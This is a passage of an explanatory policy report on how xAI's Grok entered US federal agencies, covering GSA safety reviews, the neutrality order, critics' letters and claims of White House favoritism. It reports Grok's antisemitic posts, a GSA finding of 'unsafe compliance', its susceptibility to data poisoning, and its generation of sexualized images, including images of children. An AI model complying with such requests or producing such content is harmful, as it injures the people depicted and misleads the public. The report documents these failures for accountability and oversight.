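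A GSA official told FedScoop that the safety team had tried to reproduce the July failures in Grok 3 and Grok 4, looked for their root cause, and tested for "any systemic biases". GSA's data office then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines. The official gave no scores and did not say whether "systemic biases" meant political ones.

Even so, GSA kept Grok off USAi, its platform for trying out AI models. Grok was missing when FedScoop covered the launch in August 2025, and GSA told FedScoop that month that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination". But Grok was still missing after GSA had cleared it and signed a deal for it. Fast Company's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok* attributed its absence to continuing safety tests.

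By February 2026 a GSA team had circulated a much harsher report among the agency's top officials. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) quoted its finding that Grok's failures went beyond unusual cases and "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". The report meant that Grok, at least without added protections, too often did what users asked when it should have refused. USAi displayed xAI's logo at the time but didn't offer Grok, largely because of safety concerns, the Journal's sources said.

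Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing service, replied that the agency "rigorously" evaluates models, including xAI's, and had "followed established procedures". He stood by the decision to keep Grok "on schedule", apparently meaning GSA's purchasing catalog. His statement, as the Journal quoted it, did not address the finding of unsafe compliance.

Defense and intelligence officials had been worried about Grok for longer. During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue it, partly because its training data was hard to trace and xAI had done too little red teaming. A classified National Security Agency (NSA) review in November 2024 found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, such as Claude. Later, the team under Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, circulated memos questioning whether Grok fit government ethics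 and standards. The Journal attributed these accounts to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell responded that the department was "excited" to have xAI on board.

These reviews are mostly about safety and security, and a model could satisfy the NSA and still favor one party in every answer. But two of the complaints bear on truth-seeking. People who had reviewed Grok for the government told The Wall Street Journal that it was more susceptible than other models to "data poisoning", in which manipulated or inaccurate material corrupts a model's data. A model that absorbs planted falsehoods may repeat them. The other complaint, that Grok complies with unsafe requests, resembles xAI's own diagnosis of what went wrong on July 8, which was that Grok put agreeing with a thread ahead of refusing an unsavory request. Neither complaint shows whether anyone encoded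 a political judgment in Grok.

Congressional oversight of Grok at the Pentagon has had a similar focus. In March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ten questions and requests about Grok in classified systems. Warren (2026) mentioned Grok's antisemitic content but asked about leaks, cyberattacks, testing and targeting errors rather than ideological neutrality. M-26-04's requirements don't apply to national security systems anyway.

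### Grok on USAi now

USAi has since added Grok. Its *API Documentation* lists Grok 4, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.6, although the available models vary by customer. The page is undated but recent enough to include OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol. GSA does not appear to have explained publicly what changed after February.

On USAi, xAI's and OpenAI's models run behind a Microsoft content filter for hate, self-harm, sexual material and violence. The filter might well have caught some of the July 8 posts, but a partisan answer about taxes doesn't fall into any of its categories. The system prompts in USAi's chat tool echo the order, with instructions such as "Prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and tell models not to recommend political views. Agencies that build applications on the platform don't get these prompts and have to write their own.

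With such protections, Grok on USAi is probably safer and more neutral than Grok on X. But a balanced answer on USAi may result more from GSA's prompt than from xAI's model, and the order requires the LLM itself to follow the principles.

No agency appears to have published a finding on whether Grok meets the neutrality standard. M-26-04 doesn't require them to publish one, so they can keep their evidence and conclusions private. A commentary in Tech Policy Press called on OMB to suspend Grok and release any safety tests, red-teaming results or risk assessments behind GSA's decision.

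GSA is promoting USAi partly by pointing to its testing. Ryan Palmer, who leads the agency's AI architecture, said in October 2026 that GSA does "most of the boring work" so that other agencies "can just rapidly turn the key", according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). Agencies that accept the offer will rely on GSA's judgment of Grok, which outsiders can't check unless GSA publishes its test results.

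## How did Grok reach federal agencies, and was the standard applied selectively?

Since September 2025, every federal agency has been able to buy Grok for 42 cents. Democratic lawmakers and advocacy groups see a double standard, strict on "woke" AI and lenient on Musk's chatbot. There is fairly good evidence that the White House helped get Grok into the government, but much less evidence that officials held any other company to the neutrality rule.

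### From the Pentagon to America.gov

On July 14, 2025, six days after the Hitler posts, xAI announced Grok for Government, a version of its chatbot for public agencies. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reported that the company also announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million and a place on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule. Trump signed the neutrality order nine days later. The timing looked bad, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI got Pentagon awards with the same ceiling, according to *Grok’s “MechaHitler” meltdown didn’t stop xAI from winning $200M military deal* (Brodkin, 2025).

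xAI had more trouble reaching civilian agencies. GSA employees met xAI representatives on June 4, and xAI was apparently going to get a deal like the $1-per-agency ones OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August. Wired reported that the plan collapsed after Grok's antisemitic posts, which two of its sources believed were the reason, according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. Carahsoft, which resells software to the government, stopped listing xAI among its federal offerings. Musk and Trump's public falling-out over the president's spending bill may also have contributed to the collapse.

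Then the White House apparently intervened. "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH," Gruenbaum wrote to GSA staff in August, in an email that Wired obtained. By the end of the month, agencies could buy Grok 3 and Grok 4 on GSA's online marketplace. Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* noted the reason for the change was unclear.

On September 25, GSA announced a OneGov agreement with xAI. OneGov agreements offer one supplier's product to all agencies on the same terms. Grok would cost each agency 42 cents until March 2027. At 18 months, the agreement was the longest OneGov deal for AI up to then, and xAI promised to provide engineers to help agencies set Grok up.

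In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would add Grok to GenAI.mil, its portal for using AI models on unclassified work. By May, xAI was one of seven companies deploying AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a GSA-run site where a chatbot built on Grok and Google's Gemini answers the public's questions about federal services. When the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that official sources show no widespread fraud that changed the outcome. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the site began refusing "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch. These refusals probably don't breach the truth-seeking principle, because they state nothing false, but they do withhold a settled fact from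 the person who asked. Stan doesn't say which model wrote the replies, so the episode is little use for judging Grok.

### How much do agencies use it?

Civilian agencies have shown little interest in Grok. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) examined the government's 2025 inventory of AI uses and found more than 400 that named a vendor. Only three involved Grok or xAI. OpenAI's models, including those inside Microsoft Copilot, accounted for 234, Google's products for 33 and Claude for 26.

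The count is rough because many agencies left the vendor's name blank and the inventory excludes the Pentagon. Reuters traced three references to pilots or tests at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission, but it also described two other agencies using Grok for first drafts and social media posts, so it's unclear what the three references cover. The OneGov deal also began only in late September, which left agencies little time to adopt Grok before the end of 2025.

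Still, the later signs Reuters found were no better for Grok. In April 2026 xAI lost a bid to build a Grok product for the Department of Veterans Affairs. A person familiar with the matter said the chatbot hadn't met the department's requirements. A Pentagon source said engineers at DARPA, the military's research agency, preferred Claude or Gemini partly because Grok is "just not the best model out there".

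Civilian offices made little use of Grok, which limits the damage it could have done there if its answers were slanted. But low use doesn't resolve the critics' objection, because the order governs what agencies buy, regardless of how often staff use it.

### What the critics object to

Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, has led the campaign against Grok. On August 28, 2025, it and more than 30 other organizations wrote to Vought asking OMB to bar Grok from all federal work (Public Citizen, 2025). J.B. Branch, who handles its technology policy, said in FedScoop's *Advocacy groups urge OMB to bar Grok from federal government* that the government's interest in Grok "smacks of hypocrisy". After the OneGov deal, Demand Progress, another of the groups, said that "words have lost all meaning" when a president who demanded neutral tools gives every agency a "'MechaHitler' AI".

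The critics make several complaints, and the neutrality standard covers only those about ideology and accuracy. The August letter cited Grok's "white genocide" replies, its replies questioning the Holocaust death toll, and reports that it had repeated climate denial talking points. At least on paper, the order was written to address complaints like these.

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, relied on a May 2025 post in which Grok wrote that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right". The post is no more reliable than Grok's explanation of its "white genocide" replies. The New York Times test of xAI's prompt changes is much better evidence for the same point.

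Grok also raised separate safety concerns. Around the end of 2025, X users got Grok to produce sexualized images of women and children, many showing real people who had not consented. According to Warren (2026), researchers estimated that Grok made more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children. In a letter of February 2, the groups again asked OMB to suspend Grok and also demanded an investigation into how it had entered federal use (Public Citizen, *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI*, 2026). xAI announced new safeguards, and Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok".

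The images may be the strongest reason to keep Grok out of government, but they have almost nothing to do with political neutrality. The groups had a better basis for this complaint in M-25-21, an April 2025 OMB memorandum that, as they read it, requires agencies to stop using an AI system if they can't adequately reduce its risks. Branch's *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* also relies mainly on safety and risk management, so an agency could accept its argument without deciding whether Grok leans right.

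Favoritism is a separate issue. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025) quoted a former Pentagon contracting official who said that xAI's contract "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months. Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government. If they had, that could be a serious procurement scandal whether or not Grok is neutral. All four companies' contracts had the same ceiling, but that doesn't settle whether xAI was favored, since Warren was asking how it was chosen.

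### Did a White House official admit that Grok breaks the rule?

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 10, 2025, two weeks before the OneGov deal. In a second letter to OMB that October, *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), Public Citizen and other groups called his answers "an official acknowledgment" that Grok's outputs violate the order. A Public Citizen press release went further, claiming he had said "multiple times" that Grok violates it.

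Kratsios's answers are more careful in the official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, asked him to commit to keeping AI that promotes antisemitic conspiracy theories out of agencies, but he committed only to carrying out the order. When she pressed him, he said her examples "obviously" weren't truth-seeking and accurate, and that Trump had signed the order to help avoid that type of behavior.

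This is a real concession about the antisemitic posts, but it is not a finding about Grok as a product, and Kratsios didn't say that agencies should stop buying it. Senator Jacky Rosen didn't take it as an admission, and her office published the exchange under the headline *Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit to Not Using AI Bot*.

Rosen also complained that xAI had answered none of the questions in a bipartisan letter she led. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), apparently the one she meant, asked what checks xAI had introduced after the unauthorized change in May and whether its tests had shown any warning signs before the July update. Answers would have helped an agency judge xAI as a supplier.

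Markey asked Kratsios whether a model would violate the rule if it stated that its developer had intentionally trained it to adopt a political viewpoint. Kratsios said that it would if it wasn't truth-seeking or accurate. Markey then read out Grok's post about appealing to the right and asked whether that should disqualify xAI from federal contracts. Kratsios began with "Yes" but then said only that the restrictions would apply to models that fail the test "as defined by the guidance that has yet to be promulgated". OMB issued that guidance three months later. The "Yes" sounds like agreement, but the rest of the answer is conditional, and Kratsios never said that Grok failed the test.

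Public Citizen's October letter also got the order of events wrong. It presented the first of these answers as a response to the Grok post, but Markey hadn't yet read the post out. The letter left out the answer given after he read it, which began with "Yes" and would have supported the groups' case better.

Markey asked about ideological bias, but Kratsios answered about truth. A model built to favor the right could breach the neutrality principle without saying anything false, for instance by choosing which true facts to mention. Kratsios had earlier answered in the same terms when Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, complained that ChatGPT endorsed gender-affirming care for children. He sympathized with Schmitt more readily, but he didn't declare ChatGPT in breach either.

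FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal* reports that Kratsios told Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, that the administration took truth-seeking seriously "no matter what type of bias may be in that particular model". This may be his most useful answer for the critics, because it commits the White House to applying the order to right-wing bias too. They can hold the White House to that commitment without claiming that Kratsios confessed anything.

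### The government's side

In August 2025, when its new deals still did not include Grok, GSA told FedScoop that it was "engaging all companies equally" and applying the same due diligence to each. It later said that its safety team had tested and cleared Grok 4. But earlier in August, Whitman had described that evaluation as unfinished, and it isn't clear whether the team had completed it when Gruenbaum ordered Grok back onto the schedule.

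Officials have said little in reply to the letters. GSA and OMB did not respond when FedScoop asked about the October letter, and xAI sent an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Edward Forst, then the nominee to run GSA, told senators he hadn't been privy to the OneGov decision, but he seemed open to looking into it. In the announcement of the deal, Gruenbaum and Musk talk about efficiency and winning the AI race, and the announcement doesn't mention the neutrality order.

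The rules themselves give the government a better defense. M-26-04 exempts national security systems, which should cover Grok's classified work, though perhaps not everything on GenAI.mil. It is also lenient about existing contracts. The Pentagon contract predates the order, and the OneGov deal predates M-26-04 by 11 weeks. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticized the memorandum for that leniency and for letting vendors evaluate themselves. If she is right, much of what looks like special treatment for Grok comes from a weak rule that would have spared any company with an early contract.

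The timing defense is only partly convincing. Trump's order was two months old when GSA signed the deal, so officials knew which principles were coming. M-26-04 also applies to new orders, including any that an agency placed for Grok in 2026. America.gov opened more than nine months after the memorandum, as a civilian service for the general public. Vought suggested asking vendors for more information for that sort of use, and GSA should be able to show what information it requested from xAI.

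In Public Citizen's *FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI's Use* (2026), dated July 14, Branch asked OMB for any final compliance determinations on Grok, its communications with xAI, and records of its role in approving federal use. He wrote that, to the group's knowledge, OMB had released none of these records. The law gives agencies 20 working days to respond, so the deadline was around mid-August. The group's page for the request shows no reply, but OMB may have replied privately or taken longer. It may also have no determination to release, because M-26-04 leaves that judgment to the agency that buys the model.

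### Did any rival pay a price?

Officials applied the standard selectively only if they penalized another company for conduct they excused in Grok. No agency is publicly known to have rejected, suspended or fined a rival for breaching the neutrality standard. OpenAI's models, the target of Schmitt's complaints, were by far the most common in the civilian inventory.

The Trump administration removed one competitor, Anthropic, from federal use in February 2026, and by May Reuters was describing Claude as "blacklisted". But that dispute was about the limits Anthropic placed on military use of its models, not about political slant. The case shows that the administration can drop an AI supplier quickly, so keeping Grok was a choice, but it doesn't show that officials interpreted the neutrality standard differently for Claude and Grok.

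Branch answers the charge of singling out Grok by saying that "governance is not comparative in that sense" and that flaws in other models don't excuse Grok's. This works well as an argument about safety, but it can't support a charge of hypocrisy, which depends on how the government treats other models.

A rule can also pressure companies without any formal penalty. Kratsios told Schmitt that the government had "a lot of leverage" because developers were eager to sell to it, and he described procurement as a way to move them toward truth-seeking models. If OpenAI or Google adjusted its chatbot out of fear of losing contracts, while xAI could count on a friendly White House, the standard would be selective in practice even if nobody enforced it. That's plausible, but showing it would require internal documents from the companies.

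For now, the evidence fits favoritism better than selective enforcement. The White House apparently intervened to get Grok listed a month after Trump signed an order that Grok's recent behavior seemed to conflict with, and nobody has produced a similar email about a rival. But the government seems to have been about equally lax in applying the standard to everyone.

### Critics who also oppose the rule

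Some of the people demanding that the government enforce the standard against Grok don't think the standard should exist. On the day Trump signed the order, Markey (2025) wrote to the heads of several AI companies, including Google's parent, OpenAI and Anthropic, and urged them to fight it as "patently unconstitutional". He objected that the government would use contracts to pressure private companies into adopting political views. At the September hearing he called this "extortion", and minutes later said it was "absolutely imperative" to apply the rule evenly. EPIC signed the first two coalition letters against Grok, then in August 2026 joined the call for GSA to drop its "unbiased AI" terms altogether.

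Axios (2025) noted that most of the groups behind the first letter object to many of Trump's policies. That may explain why they took up the issue, but it doesn't affect whether Grok breaks the rule. It is also consistent to oppose a law and insist that it apply to the president's allies while it is in force. Uneven enforcement would support Markey's objection that such vague wording gives officials too much discretion.

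If denying ChatGPT a contract because of its politics is unconstitutional, so is denying Grok one for the same reason, and Markey can't consistently want xAI disqualified for trying to appeal to the right. He can ask the administration to either enforce its rule or repeal it. Complaints about accuracy are stronger, because a government can refuse to buy a chatbot that gets the Holocaust wrong without taking a political side.

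Public Citizen has a similar problem. In the August letter, the groups wrote that until Congress passes strong legislation, "no LLM, including Grok, should be trusted for use by the federal government". Readers who agree have no special reason to object to Grok, and those who disagree may suspect the groups would have opposed any chatbot. The groups make a stronger case against Grok in particular when they focus on what Grok did.
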